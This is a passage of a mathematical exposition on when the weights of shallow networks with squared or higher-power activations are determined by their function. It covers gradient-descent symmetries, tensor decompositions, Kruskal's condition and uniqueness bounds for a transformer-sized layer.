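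This second result guarantees a low training loss but not the right S. When h is below n, the condition limits the training set to fewer than n(n+1)/2 examples, too few to determine a teacher of full rank. Gamarnik and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee, which excludes bad local minima only when N is at most a small multiple of n^2.

Gamarnik and colleagues keep gradient descent away from low-rank weights by starting it at a low enough loss. They show that every W of rank below n has a loss above a positive bound, which depends on the smallest singular value of W* and on moments of the data. With one input, one neuron and the single example x = 1 with label 1, the loss is (1 − w^2)^2, which equals 1 at w = 0. Gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) never increases the loss, so if it starts at w = 0.5, where the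 loss is about 0.56, it cannot cross zero and must end at w = 1. Gradient descent that starts below the bound approaches the teacher's function in polynomial time, given polynomially many examples. Finding such a start is easy for random teachers with more than a constant times n^2 neurons, because W*^T W* is then close to a multiple of the identity matrix and a suitable multiple of the identity is a good enough first guess.

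Networks with fixed readouts of both signs need more neurons. According to Kazemipour and colleagues, Soltanolkotabi and co-authors showed that there are no bad local minima when at least n readouts are positive and at least n are negative. The reason is the same as above. If W has rank below n, we can create a spare neuron of each sign. At a local minimum, the positive one implies v^T G v ≥ 0 for every v and the negative one implies v^T G v ≤ 0, so G = 0.

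Training the readouts as well brings back bad local minima. Kazemipour and colleagues give an example with a positive target function, zero input weights and negative readouts. Any small change to the weights keeps the output at zero or makes it negative, so the error cannot fall. Arjevani and colleagues show that such minima exist at every width, and that gradient flow either converges to one or diverges when it starts in a certain set of weights with positive volume. Random initialization becomes less likely to land in this set as the width grows. They also prove that for h ≥ n, a path leads from any weights to a global minimum without the loss exceeding its starting value. Kazemipour and colleagues had left this question open for widths between n and 2n.

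### Narrow networks and the distribution of the inputs

When h is smaller than n and examples are plentiful, spare neurons no longer settle the matter, and the input distribution becomes important. Arjevani and colleagues analyse the average squared error over the whole distribution for a teacher matrix T of rank n with distinct eigenvalues. For standard normal inputs, this error is

2 tr((S − T)^2) + (tr(S − T))^2

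The second term compares the average outputs, because the average of x^T S x is tr S. We get each stationary point among matrices of rank exactly h by keeping h eigenvectors of T, discarding the rest, and adding to each kept eigenvalue the sum of the discarded eigenvalues divided by h + 2.

For example, let T have eigenvalues 5, 2 and 1, and let the student have one neuron. Keeping the first eigenvector gives the student an eigenvalue of 5 + (2 + 1)/3 = 6. This is larger than 5 because it compensates for some of the average output that the missing neurons would have supplied. Keeping the second eigenvector gives 4, and keeping the third gives about 3.33. Only the first choice is a minimum. The second has one direction of descent and the third has two. In general, if all the eigenvalues of T are positive, only keeping the eigenvectors with the h largest eigenvalues gives a minimum.

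Gaussian inputs give the one-neuron problem unusually few stationary points. Arjevani and colleagues prove that, for some other distributions with independent, identically distributed coordinates and a sizeable set of teachers, the problem has (3^n − 1)/2 stationary points instead of n. With ten inputs, that is 29,524 instead of 10. The theorem does not establish how many of these are bad minima, so it does not show that training fails. But it means that a landscape result for Gaussian data may not carry over to narrow networks on other data. Du and Lee's result for h ≥ n holds for any data set.

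| Work | Width | Data | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soltani and Hegde | h far below n | nearly optimal number of examples | S, and W up to mixing |
| Du and Lee | h ≥ n, or h(h+1)/2 > N with a random term | any | the training loss |
| Gamarnik and colleagues | h ≥ n, teacher of rank n | independent coordinates with light tails | S, and W up to rotation |
| Arjevani and colleagues | h < n | Gaussian, compared with other distributions | S |

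Gamarnik and colleagues prove that the full-rank stationary points are the matrices QW*, where W* is the teacher's weight matrix and Q is any matrix in O(h). Their description of the result as recovering the teacher's weights therefore means recovering them up to left multiplication by an orthogonal matrix.

### Weight decay and the trace of S

Weight decay adds (λ/2)|W|^2 to the loss, where |W|^2 is the sum of all squared input weights. With readouts of 1 this sum is the trace of W^T W, so

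(λ/2)|W|^2 = (λ/2) tr S

The penalty depends on S alone. W and QW pay the same amount, and weight decay leaves the whole group O(h) intact.

Weight decay changes S by penalizing its trace. The trace of a positive semidefinite matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues, so the penalty pushes small eigenvalues to zero. For example, if ℓ(S) is half the sum of squared entries of S − T, T has eigenvalues 5, 2 and 0.1, and λ is 0.4, the best S has eigenvalues 4.8, 1.8 and 0. Du and Lee use this to bound the gap between test and training loss for bounded inputs. For a given |W|, their bound shrinks like √(log n / N) and does not depend on the number of neurons.

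A network with a low-rank S can still have many active neurons. For example, the function x_1^2 can come from one neuron with weight 1 or from four neurons with weight 0.5 each, and the weight-decay penalty is the same. Counting active neurons after weight decay may therefore overestimate the rank of S.

With fixed readouts of both signs, weight decay does remove some of the freedom. Take a neuron with readout 1 and input weights w, and another with readout −1 and input weights v. A hyperbolic rotation by t changes their total squared length to

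(|w|^2 + |v|^2) cosh 2t + 2(w·v) sinh 2t

The function stays the same as t changes, so at a minimum of the penalized loss this expression's derivative at t = 0, which is 4w·v, must be zero. Every positive neuron is therefore perpendicular to every negative one. For x_1^2 − x_2^2, the original weights have total squared length 2, while the equivalent weights with rows (1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.25) have 4.25, so weight decay selects the original.

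Because the positive neurons are perpendicular to the negative ones, they produce the part of S with positive eigenvalues, and the negative neurons produce the rest. The function determines each part. The penalty therefore reduces O(p,q) to O(p) acting on the positive neurons and O(q) acting on the negative ones, which removes pq dimensions. With five neurons of each sign, 20 of the 45 mixing dimensions remain, and with one of each, none do. An analyst can now report the span of the positive neurons, which the function alone does not determine. Trained readouts change the penalty, as the section on squared ReLU explains.

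### Gradient descent inherits its basis from the start

Small rotations of the neurons change W in directions AW, where A is antisymmetric (A^T = −A). The inner product of such a direction with the gradient 2WG is −2 tr(W^T A W G). This trace is zero because W^T A W is antisymmetric and G is symmetric, so gradient flow never moves along the rotation directions. *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2022) proves that the loss gradient is perpendicular to every continuous symmetry direction.

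For some symmetries, such as hyperbolic rotations, this perpendicularity yields a quantity that stays constant during training. Without weight decay, gradient flow preserves w·v for every positive neuron w and negative neuron v, because the two neurons' changes cancel in the product. Weight decay makes w·v shrink as e^(−2λt), which agrees with the minimum found above, where w and v are perpendicular. Zhao and colleagues' method gives no conserved quantity for ordinary rotations. Perpendicularity constrains how two neurons move relative to each other at each moment, but it does not determine their final positions.

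The update rule itself tells us more. One step of gradient descent with step size η replaces W by

W − 2ηWG = W(I − 2ηG)

The matrix in brackets depends on S and the data, but not on which factor W represents S. After many steps the weights are W_0Φ, where W_0 is the initial weight matrix and Φ is the product of all these n × n matrices, so training applies the same linear map to every neuron's initial input weights. If we start from QW_0 instead, S begins at the same value, every step uses the same matrices, and training ends at QW_0Φ. The two runs compute the same function at every step. This also holds with random mini-batches, ordinary momentum and weight decay, as long as both runs see the same batches.

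If the entries of W_0 are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance, QW_0 is as probable as W_0 for every Q in O(h), as with the random teachers of the previous section. By the argument above, the trained weights have the same symmetry, so given the final S, the neurons' basis is random, with every rotated version equally likely. Some initializations, such as uniform random entries, are not rotation-invariant and can make some bases more likely, but this preference comes from the distribution used to draw W_0.

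For the target 4x_1^2 + x_2^2, with standard normal inputs and two neurons, gradient flow from the small start (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) ends with the neurons (2, 0) and (0, 1), one per input. If the start is rotated by the 53 degrees of the previous section, gradient flow ends with (1.2, 0.8) and (−1.6, 0.6). The two runs have identical loss curves, but an analyst who saw only the first run might conclude that the network had learned to separate the inputs.

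With too few examples, the starting weights also affect S. Dong and Cheng trained square networks on fewer than n(n+1)/2 examples from several random starts. The trained networks nearly fitted the data but had different matrices S, whose singular values fell off at different rates. Networks with similar weight norms could have quite different S. Dong and Cheng did not identify a single measure of complexity that training minimizes.

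A preference for flat minima, which some researchers attribute to stochastic gradient descent, cannot select a basis either. For a network with readouts of 1, multiplying W by Q rotates the weight space, so the Hessian of the loss has the same eigenvalues at QW as at W. All rotated versions of the network are therefore equally flat. Hyperbolic rotations, like the rescalings discussed earlier, stretch the weight space and can change flatness.

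Dong and Cheng also tested which measures of curvature predict how fast the loss falls in short training runs. They used the logistic loss because the squared loss has the same curvature at every S. The trace and overall size of the second derivatives with respect to S predicted this speed better than condition numbers with respect to the weights did. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing symmetries, because a condition number measures how uneven the curvature is rather than how large. In *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, Miyagawa (2026) develops a more general theory of flatness without symmetry directions but tests it on ReLU networks.

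### Optimizers that treat each weight separately

The random-basis argument requires that rotating the neurons before an update give the same result as rotating them after it. Adam, a standard optimizer, does not have this property. It keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight and divides that weight's step by the square root of this average. Rotating the neurons mixes the gradients of different weights, but Adam still scales each weight's step separately.

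The difference appears at the first step, when Adam moves every weight with a non-zero gradient by about η, whatever the size of the gradient. In the example above, let the initial weights be much smaller than η. From the unrotated start, only two weights have non-zero gradients, and the neurons become roughly (η, 0) and (0, η). From the rotated start, all four weights move, and the neurons become roughly (η, η) and (−η, η). The two networks started with the same function, but after one step the first computes η^2(x_1^2 + x_2^2) and the second computes twice that.

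Adam can therefore favour some bases over others, but that does not make the favoured basis meaningful, because the labels depend on the teacher's neurons only through the matrix S. The neurons Adam favours could resemble the teacher's only by coincidence, for instance if both had many zero weights. The landscape theorems do not cover this question, and Dong and Cheng's experiments compare starts and equivalent weights, not optimizers. A direct test would be to train with Adam from many rotated copies of one start and check whether the final neurons agree. Agreement would establish that Adam has a preferred basis, but showing that this basis is meaningful would still require a comparison with a teacher of known structure.

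A penalty term can also fix the basis. Kazemipour and colleagues propose one that is zero only when the network's weights form the eigenvalue decomposition of S. They introduced it to escape bad local minima, but it also removes the rotation freedom when the eigenvalues are distinct, because the neurons must then point along the eigenvectors of S.

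## Squared activations with several outputs: the rotation usually disappears

A second output is usually enough to fix the neurons, without relying on a penalty or an optimizer. Both outputs use the same hidden neurons, so a rotation leaves the function unchanged only if it preserves both outputs, and for most weights no rotation does.

With m outputs, neuron i has one readout weight a_ij for each output j. Output j is the quadratic form x^T S_j x with

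S_j = a_1j w_1 w_1^T + … + a_hj w_h w_h^T = W^T D_j W

The diagonal matrix D_j contains the readout weights to output j. As with one output, the function determines each matrix S_j, but here all m equations contain the same W.

Counting dimensions shows why two outputs can be enough to remove the rotation. If the rows of W are linearly independent, the mixing matrices that preserve the first output have h(h−1)/2 free dimensions. Written in terms of the mixed neurons, the second output usually contains products of two different neurons. A readout can only form weighted sums of squares, so the coefficients of all h(h−1)/2 products must be zero. There are as many conditions as free dimensions, and usually only the trivial symmetries satisfy them.

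### Finding the neurons from two matrices

Start with two outputs, as many neurons as inputs and an invertible W. If every neuron has a non-zero readout to the second output, S_2 is invertible, and

S_1 S_2^(−1) = W^T D_1 W W^(−1) D_2^(−1) (W^T)^(−1) = W^T (D_1 D_2^(−1)) (W^T)^(−1)

Multiplying both sides by W^T on the right and comparing column i gives

S_1 S_2^(−1) w_i = (a_i1/a_i2) w_i

The neurons' input weights are therefore the eigenvectors of S_1 S_2^(−1), and each eigenvalue is the ratio of the corresponding neuron's readout weights. This is simultaneous diagonalization, which means finding coordinates in which neither of two quadratic forms has cross terms. Here the coordinates are the weighted sums w_i·x.

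If the ratios all differ, each eigenvector is unique up to length and sign. Because S_2 is invertible, any other n-neuron network for the same function must also have an invertible weight matrix and non-zero readouts to the second output. Its weight vectors are therefore the same eigenvectors, and D_j = (W^T)^(−1) S_j W^(−1) then determines its readouts.

Take the network

f(x) = (3, 1)(2x_1 + x_2)^2 + (1, 1)(x_1 + x_2)^2

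Its outputs are 13x_1^2 + 14x_1x_2 + 4x_2^2 and 5x_1^2 + 6x_1x_2 + 2x_2^2, which gives these matrices:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| S_1 | 13, 7 | 7, 4 |
| S_2 | 5, 3 | 3, 2 |
| S_2^(−1) | 2, −3 | −3, 5 |
| S_1 S_2^(−1) | 5, −4 | 2, −1 |

The last matrix has trace 4 and determinant 3, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. An eigenvector (v_1, v_2) for the eigenvalue 3 satisfies 5v_1 − 4v_2 = 3v_1, so it points along (2, 1). For the eigenvalue 1, the same row gives the direction (1, 1). These are the directions of the two neurons, and the eigenvalues are their readout ratios.

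The second output alone would allow a rotation. Rotating the neurons by 53 degrees, as in the earlier examples, gives (2, 1.4) and (−1, −0.2), whose squares still add up to the second output. To produce the first output as well, their readouts c and e would have to satisfy 4c + e = 13, 5.6c + 0.4e = 14 and 1.96c + 0.04e = 4. The first two equations give c = 2.2 and e = 4.2, but these values make the left side of the third 4.48 instead of 4, so no readouts work.

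With fewer neurons than inputs, S_2 has no inverse. If the rows of W are independent, we can use its pseudoinverse, which inverts S_2 on the space those rows span. In the three-input example of Usevich and colleagues, the readout vectors (4, 8) and (1, −1) have different ratios, 0.5 and −1, so that network has no equivalents beyond reordering and rescaling. If some readouts to the second output are zero, or there are more than two outputs, two random weighted sums of the matrices S_j can replace S_1 and S_2. The method then works whenever the rows of W are independent, all readout vectors are non-zero, and no two readout vectors are parallel.

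With real weights, n squared neurons cannot compute every pair of quadratic forms. For x_1^2 − x_2^2 and 2x_1x_2, for example, the matrix S_1 S_2^(−1) is a quarter turn, which has no real eigenvectors. Three neurons can compute this pair, since 2x_1x_2 = (x_1 + x_2)^2 − x_1^2 − x_2^2. In *Expressivity of Shallow Neural Networks Over Finite Fields*, Zubkov, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted such pairs for weights from a finite field. With two inputs and two outputs, two squared neurons could compute only about half of all pairs. With complex weights, two squared neurons can compute almost all pairs.

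### Equal and nearly equal ratios

Two neurons with the same ratio have parallel readout vectors. If both neurons in the example had readouts (3, 1), the two outputs would be multiples of one quadratic form, and every rotation would preserve both. The matrix S_1 S_2^(−1) would be three times the identity, so every nonzero vector would be an eigenvector.

In a larger network with independent input weights, neurons with parallel readout vectors can mix with one another but not with the rest. A group of g such neurons has g(g−1)/2 dimensions of mixing. Ten neurons in two groups of five therefore have 20 dimensions, compared with 45 when the network has ten neurons and only one output.

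A classifier with two classes usually turns its two outputs into probabilities that depend only on their difference, x^T (S_1 − S_2) x. If only the probabilities must stay the same, the network effectively has one output, and the neurons can mix again. With ten classes, there are nine independent differences, which are enough to fix generic neurons when h ≤ n.

Nearly equal ratios make the neurons hard to recover. Suppose the neurons are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with readout vectors (1.01, 1) and (1, 1). Then S_2 is the identity matrix, and S_1 is diagonal with entries 1.01 and 1. An error ε in the off-diagonal entry of S_1 turns the eigenvectors by an angle θ with

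tan 2θ = 2ε/0.01

where 0.01 is the gap between the two ratios. An error of 0.005 turns the estimated neurons by 22.5 degrees. If the first readout vector were (3, 1), the gap would be 2, and the same error would turn them by only 0.14 degrees.

Training may also fail to distinguish such neurons. If we rotate them by 45 degrees and give both the readouts (1.005, 1), the second output stays the same and the first changes by only 0.005|x_1^2 − x_2^2|. Noise in the labels could easily hide this difference.

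With two outputs and many neurons, some ratios will almost inevitably be close. Readout vectors with two entries lie in a plane, and only the line each one lies along matters, so the lines for 768 neurons all fall within 180 degrees. The average gap between neighbouring lines is 0.23 degrees, slightly less than the 0.28 degrees between (1.01, 1) and (1, 1). The function determines such a network in exact arithmetic, but small errors can make the neurons impossible to recover in practice. More outputs help, because random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost perpendicular.

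### INDSCAL and three-way tensors

If there are more neurons than inputs, W^T has more columns than rows, and the eigenvectors of S_1 S_2^(−1) are no longer the neurons. To treat this case, stack the matrices S_1, …, S_m into an n × n × m array with entries

T_pqj = w_1p w_1q a_1j + … + w_hp w_hq a_hj

where w_ip is neuron i's weight on input p. This array is a three-way tensor. It is partly symmetric, because exchanging p and q changes nothing. Each neuron contributes one rank-one term, whose entries are products of one number per index. Usevich and colleagues show that the network is unique up to the trivial symmetries exactly when the decomposition of its tensor into such terms is unique.

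Psychologists studied this decomposition long before it was applied to neural networks. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014), in *Generic Uniqueness Conditions for the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition and INDSCAL*, identify it with Carroll and Chang's INDSCAL (individual differences in multidimensional scaling) model. In that model, each matrix comes from one person's judgements of how much stimuli differ. Everyone uses the same dimensions but weights them differently. The people correspond to our outputs, the stimuli to inputs, the shared dimensions to neurons and the personal weights to readouts. Differences between people fix the axes, just as differences between outputs fix the neurons. Engineers now use the same decomposition to separate mixed signals, even when there are more sources than sensors, which corresponds to a network with more neurons than inputs.

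### Kruskal's condition

The best-known uniqueness theorem for three-way tensors is Kruskal's, from 1977. It uses the k-rank of a list of vectors, which is the largest k such that every k of them are linearly independent. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have k-rank 2. If we replace (1, 1) with (2, 0), the ordinary rank is still 2, but the k-rank drops to 1 because (1, 0) and (2, 0) are parallel.

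As Domanov and De Lathauwer (2013) state it in *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of Third-Order Tensors*, a decomposition into h terms is unique if its three k-ranks add up to at least 2h + 2. In a network of squares, two of the three lists are the same, so the condition is

2k_W + k_A ≥ 2h + 2

where k_W is the k-rank of the input weights and k_A that of the readout vectors. When the input weights are independent, k_W = h, so k_A has to be at least 2. This means that no two readout vectors are parallel, in agreement with the eigenvector method.

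The condition also covers some networks with more neurons than inputs. One example has three inputs, four neurons and four outputs, with input weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Any three of these weight vectors are independent, so k_W = 3. The four readout vectors are also chosen to be independent, so k_A = 4. The left side of the condition is then 10, exactly what the theorem requires.

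Now change the last neuron to (1, 1, 0). It lies in the same plane as the first two, so k_W drops to 2 and the condition fails. Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary in general, so this alone doesn't prove that alternatives exist. Here they do, because

(x_1 + x_2)^2 = 2x_1^2 + 2x_2^2 − (x_1 − x_2)^2

We can replace the neuron (1, 1, 0) with (1, −1, 0) without changing any output if we reverse the sign of its readouts and add twice its old readout vector to those of the first two neurons. A similar replacement works whenever the input weights of three neurons lie in one plane, however many outputs the network has. The squares of any three directions in a plane, no two of them parallel, generate every quadratic form on that plane, so we can switch to any other such three directions and adjust the readouts.

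Generic weights have the largest k-ranks that their dimensions allow. If there are also more neurons than inputs, Kruskal's condition becomes h ≤ n + m/2 − 1 when m ≤ h, and h ≤ 2n − 2 when m > h. With 8 inputs and 20 outputs, the condition guarantees uniqueness for up to 14 neurons. Usevich and colleagues note that standard polynomial-time tensor algorithms can recover the weights in this range.

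### Better bounds for generic weights

Domanov and De Lathauwer prove uniqueness for larger numbers of neurons, provided that the weights are generic. Their bounds depend on how the numbers of inputs, outputs and neurons compare:

| Range | Generic weights are unique if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ≤ n < h ≤ m | h ≤ n(n−1)/2 | n = 8, m = 28: 28 neurons |
| n ≤ m ≤ h | h ≤ (2n + 2m + 1 − √(8n + 8m + 1))/2 | n = 8, m = 20: 21 neurons |
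| m ≤ n ≤ h | h ≤ (m + 3n − 1 − √((m−n)^2 + 2m + 6n − 3))/2 | n = 768, m = 10: 775 neurons |

The bound in the first row of the table comes from counting dimensions. If the readout matrix A has rank h, which requires at least as many outputs as neurons, weighted sums of the outputs can isolate each neuron's square. The network then has alternatives only if some other square is a combination of these h squares. Squares of linear functions form an n-dimensional set in the space of quadratic forms, which has n(n+1)/2 dimensions. We therefore expect combinations of h random squares to include no other squares as long as h + n is at most n(n+1)/2.

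Usevich and colleagues give an upper limit on h that holds for any number of outputs. If h exceeds n(n+1)/2, the neurons' squares are linearly dependent, so there are coefficients c_i, not all zero, for which c_1(w_1·x)^2 + … + c_h(w_h·x)^2 is zero for every x. Adding c_i v to the readout vector of each neuron i, for any fixed vector v, then leaves the function unchanged.

### A transformer-sized layer

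Transformers typically contain layers with d inputs, 4d hidden neurons and d outputs. Suppose such a layer used squared activations and no biases. For d = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, it would have 3,072 hidden neurons.

Kruskal's condition covers at most (3d − 2)/2 neurons, which is 1,151 for d = 768. Because m = n, the last two rows of the table both apply, and they cover about 2d − 2√d and 2d − √(2d) neurons, or 1,481 and 1,496. All three bounds are below 2d for every d, so none reaches 4d. If the layer had at least 3,072 outputs, the first row would cover it, since that row's limit for 768 inputs is 294,528 neurons.

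Counting parameters suggests that 768 outputs could be enough. The layer has 3,072 × 1,536 = 4,718,592 weights, or 4,715,520 after we subtract one scale factor per neuron. Its function consists of 768 symmetric matrices with 295,296 free entries each, so the target space has 226,787,328 dimensions. The set of functions the layer can compute has about 2% as many. By this count, the layer could have up to 147,744 neurons before the parameters outnumbered the dimensions of the target space.

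However, this count can only rule out uniqueness, not prove it. A one-output network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons has 5,000 parameters after rescaling and 5,050 target dimensions, so it also passes. Yet there is a 1,225-dimensional family of ways to mix its neurons without changing its output.

### From dimension to uniqueness

Newer theorems from algebraic geometry settle the remaining cases for this layer. They concern Segre–Veronese varieties, which for squared networks are the sets of all contributions a(w·x)^2 that one neuron can make. The proof first shows that the functions h neurons can compute form a set of the expected dimension, h(n + m − 1), and then deduces uniqueness.

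The result on dimension comes from *Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties* (Blomenhofer and Casarotti, 2023). Varying one neuron's weights changes the function in n + m − 1 independent directions. The set of functions has the expected dimension if the directions of h random neurons are all linearly independent. Blomenhofer and Casarotti add random neurons one at a time and track the overlap, the number of dimensions that the span of the next neuron's directions shares with the span of the earlier ones.

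The overlap starts at zero. Once it is positive, it must grow with every new neuron until the span fills the target space. Suppose instead that it stayed the same after one more neuron. Then exchanging an earlier neuron for another random one would not change the shared directions. Exchanging all of the earlier neurons in turn would show that these directions lie in the span for every generic choice of neurons. The directions with this property form a subspace preserved by all invertible changes of the input and output coordinates, and the only such subspaces are zero and the whole target space. Since the overlap is positive, the subspace is not zero, so the span must already fill the target space.

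The overlap can never exceed n + m − 1, so at most n + m − 1 neurons lie between the first overlap and a full span. Filling the target space takes at least as many neurons as its dimension divided by n + m − 1. There is therefore no overlap as long as

h ≤ m n(n+1) / (2(n + m − 1)) − (n + m − 1)

For the transformer-sized layer, this means up to 146,209 neurons.

Uniqueness follows from a theorem in *Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties* (Massarenti and Mella, 2022). For our networks, h generic neurons are unique if h + 1 neurons give the expected dimension and (h + 1)(n + m − 1) is at most the dimension of the target space. The theorem also requires a geometric condition, which Segre–Veronese varieties meet because they are smooth. Together, the two results guarantee uniqueness for up to 146,208 neurons, far more than the layer's 3,072.

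| Result for 768 inputs and 768 outputs | Number of neurons |
|---|---|
| Kruskal's condition | 1,151 |
| Domanov and De Lathauwer | 1,496 |
| Blomenhofer and Casarotti | 146,208 |
| Upper limit from counting parameters | 147,744 |

Massarenti and Mella combined their theorem with an older bound on dimension from *On secant defectiveness and identifiability of Segre-Veronese varieties* (2020). For this layer, the result covers only 191 neurons, fewer than Kruskal's condition covers. *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties* (Massarenti and Mella, 2025) gives a later theorem for deep networks with several outputs, but it requires a degree of at least 2h − 1, which for squares allows only one neuron per hidden layer.

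The exact limit for squares is not known in general. Abo, Brambilla and colleagues (2024), in *Non-defectivity of Segre-Veronese varieties*, settle the question of dimension when every degree is at least three. A squared network with several outputs corresponds to degrees 1 and 2, because its function is linear in the readouts and quadratic in the input weights. Abo and colleagues note that the classification for such low degrees is incomplete and includes several known exceptions.

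These geometric theorems concern complex weights, but generic uniqueness carries over to real ones. Domanov and De Lathauwer explain that the exceptional complex weights satisfy a non-trivial polynomial equation, whose real solutions have measure zero.

A toy model can have a freedom in its weights that a full-sized layer with the same proportions lacks. For d inputs, 4d neurons and d outputs, the theorem of Blomenhofer and Casarotti guarantees uniqueness from d = 23 onwards. For d up to 14, the parameters outnumber the dimensions of the target space, so every function has infinitely many non-equivalent sets of weights. With 14 inputs and 56 neurons, for example, there are 1,512 parameters after accounting for rescaling but only 1,470 dimensions.

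Neither argument covers the cases from 15 to 22, but a computer can check them one by one. We draw random weights for 4d + 1 neurons and compute the rank of the matrix of derivatives of the function with respect to the weights. If the rank is (4d + 1)(2d − 1), the dimension is as expected, and Massarenti and Mella's theorem implies uniqueness for 4d neurons.

### Nine outputs are enough

A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons needs far fewer than 768 outputs for uniqueness. *From non Defectivity to Identifiability* (2019) contains a sharper result for networks with many more inputs than outputs, roughly when n exceeds the cube of m. With 768 inputs and nine outputs, it guarantees uniqueness for up to 3,423 neurons. With eight outputs, counting parameters already rules it out:

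| Outputs | Parameters after rescaling | Dimension of the target space | Generic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,359,296 | 295,296 | infinitely many alternatives |
| 8 | 2,380,800 | 2,362,368 | infinitely many alternatives |
| 9 | 2,383,872 | 2,657,664 | unique |
| 768 | 4,715,520 | 226,787,328 | unique |

The result for nine outputs implies the one for 768. Any alternative weights for the full layer must reproduce its first nine outputs, so their neurons must be the original ones up to order and scale. The squares of these neurons are linearly independent, which fixes the remaining readouts. The 2019 theorem therefore already settled the transformer-sized case, even though its conditions exclude layers with equal numbers of inputs and outputs.

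These results hold for generic weights, but training may produce special ones, such as neurons with zero readouts or three neurons in one plane. Kruskal's condition applies to particular weights, but it cannot cover 3,072 neurons here, and computing a k-rank can require checking very many subsets. A more practical test is to compute the rank of the matrix of derivatives at the trained weights. If the rank equals the number of weights minus h, no continuous mixing is possible near those weights, though distant alternatives could still exist. The geometric proofs also don't give a method for finding the neurons from the function, so even when the neurons of a wide layer are unique, there may be no efficient way to recover them.

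## Cubic and higher powers, and what a learner recovers from data

With squared activations and one output, the neurons can always mix. With cubes, one output is usually enough to fix them. Take the two neurons from the previous section, with input weights (2, 1) and (1, 1), and cube them instead of squaring them:

f(x) = (2x_1 + x_2)^3 + (x_1 + x_2)^3

The second derivatives of f form a symmetric matrix, the Hessian, and each neuron contributes 6(w_i·x) w_i w_i^T to it. At a fixed input x this is, up to the factor 6, the matrix of a squared network with the same input weights and with w_i·x as its readouts. Another input gives another matrix with the same input weights but different readouts, just as a second output does for squares. Dividing by 6, we get:

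| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| H_1, at input (1, 0) | 9, 5 | 5, 3 |
| H_2, at input (0, 1) | 5, 3 | 3, 2 |
| H_2^(−1) | 2, −3 | −3, 5 |
| H_1 H_2^(−1) | 3, −2 | 1, 0 |

The last matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 1, with eigenvectors along (2, 1) and (1, 1). These are the directions of the two neurons.

For degree k, neuron i contributes k(k−1) a_i (w_i·x)^(k−2) w_i w_i^T to the Hessian. When k is 2, the factor (w_i·x)^(k−2) equals 1, so the Hessian is 2S at every input, and evaluating it at another input does not give a different matrix to compare.

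### One symmetric tensor contains the whole function

For cubes, an n × n × n array takes the place of the matrix S. Its entries are

T_pqr = a_1 w_1p w_1q w_1r + … + a_h w_hp w_hq w_hr

where w_ip is neuron i's weight on input p. Changing the order of p, q and r does not change the entry, so T is a symmetric tensor of order three. For the activation t^k the array has k indices, and each neuron contributes a product of k of its weights. The coefficients of the polynomial f are the entries of T, each multiplied by the number of ways to order its indices, so the function determines the tensor and the tensor determines the function.

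Arjevani and colleagues therefore identify the functions of a width-h network with the symmetric tensors of rank at most h, which are the sums of at most h such one-neuron terms. As with networks that have several squared outputs, the weights are unique up to the trivial symmetries exactly when the decomposition into these terms is unique. For odd k, a factor of −1 passes through the activation, so every non-zero readout can be rescaled to 1. Unlike with squares, the sign of a readout therefore does not matter.

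A short argument shows that the two neurons of x_1^3 + x_2^3 are fixed. The Hessian is diagonal with entries 6x_1 and 6x_2, so its determinant is 36x_1x_2. If another pair of cubed neurons computes the same function, its Hessian has the determinant

36 a_1 a_2 (det W)^2 (w_1·x)(w_2·x)

The two expressions must agree for every x. Since a polynomial factors in only one way, up to constants, w_1·x and w_2·x must be multiples of x_1 and x_2. The same argument works for n neurons with n inputs and any k ≥ 3, if the input weights are independent and no readout is zero.

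Two real cubed neurons cannot compute every cubic polynomial in two inputs. For example, the Hessian determinant of x_1^3 − 3x_1x_2^2 is −36(x_1^2 + x_2^2), which has no real linear factors, so this function needs three real neurons, or two with complex weights. Arjevani and colleagues note that three cubed neurons can compute every cubic in two inputs.

### How many neurons one output can fix

With more neurons than inputs, we can start by counting dimensions. Each neuron has n + 1 weights, one of which only sets its scale, so h neurons have hn effective parameters. A polynomial of degree k in n variables, with all terms of that degree, has C(n+k−1, k) coefficients, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The number of parameters reaches the number of coefficients at a width of

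C(n+k−1, k) / n

For cubes this threshold is (n+1)(n+2)/6. Above it, generic functions of the network have infinitely many non-equivalent sets of weights. Below it, the count allows uniqueness but does not prove it. For squares, uniqueness can fail even below the corresponding threshold.

The Alexander–Hirschowitz theorem shows that the count gives the right dimension for k ≥ 3, with four exceptions. Arjevani and colleagues state the theorem in terms of the smallest width at which the network's functions have positive volume in the space of polynomials. This width is the threshold rounded up, except for fourth powers with three, four or five inputs and cubes with five inputs, which need one more neuron.

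With fourth powers and three inputs, five neurons are not enough, even though they have 15 weights and f has 15 coefficients. Small changes to neuron i's weights change f by multiples of (w_i·x)^3 (v·x), for any vector v. Arjevani and colleagues show that, if no readout is zero, these changes fail to produce every polynomial of degree k exactly when some non-zero polynomial P of degree k has zero gradient at all the weight vectors. A quadratic form q in three variables has six coefficients, so we can always choose a non-zero q that vanishes at the five weight vectors. Then P = q^2 meets the condition, because its gradient, 2q∇q, is zero wherever q is. Small changes to the five neurons' weights therefore cannot change f in every direction. The same construction explains the exceptions with four inputs (nine neurons) and five inputs (fourteen neurons).

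For uniqueness, Arjevani and colleagues cite a theorem from the literature on tensors. If k is at least 3 and the width is below the threshold, generic weights are unique up to the trivial symmetries, apart from three cases:

- sixth powers with three inputs and nine neurons;
- fourth powers with four inputs and eight neurons;
- cubes with six inputs and nine neurons.

In these three cases a generic function has exactly two decompositions if complex weights are allowed, so the networks are still finitely identifiable.

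Their wording puts the limit at the smallest width with positive volume, which is slightly too generous. It would admit five fourth-power neurons with three inputs, whose 15 parameters produce only a 14-dimensional set of functions, so generic weights have infinitely many alternatives. The limit has to be the threshold itself, before the correction for the four exceptions:

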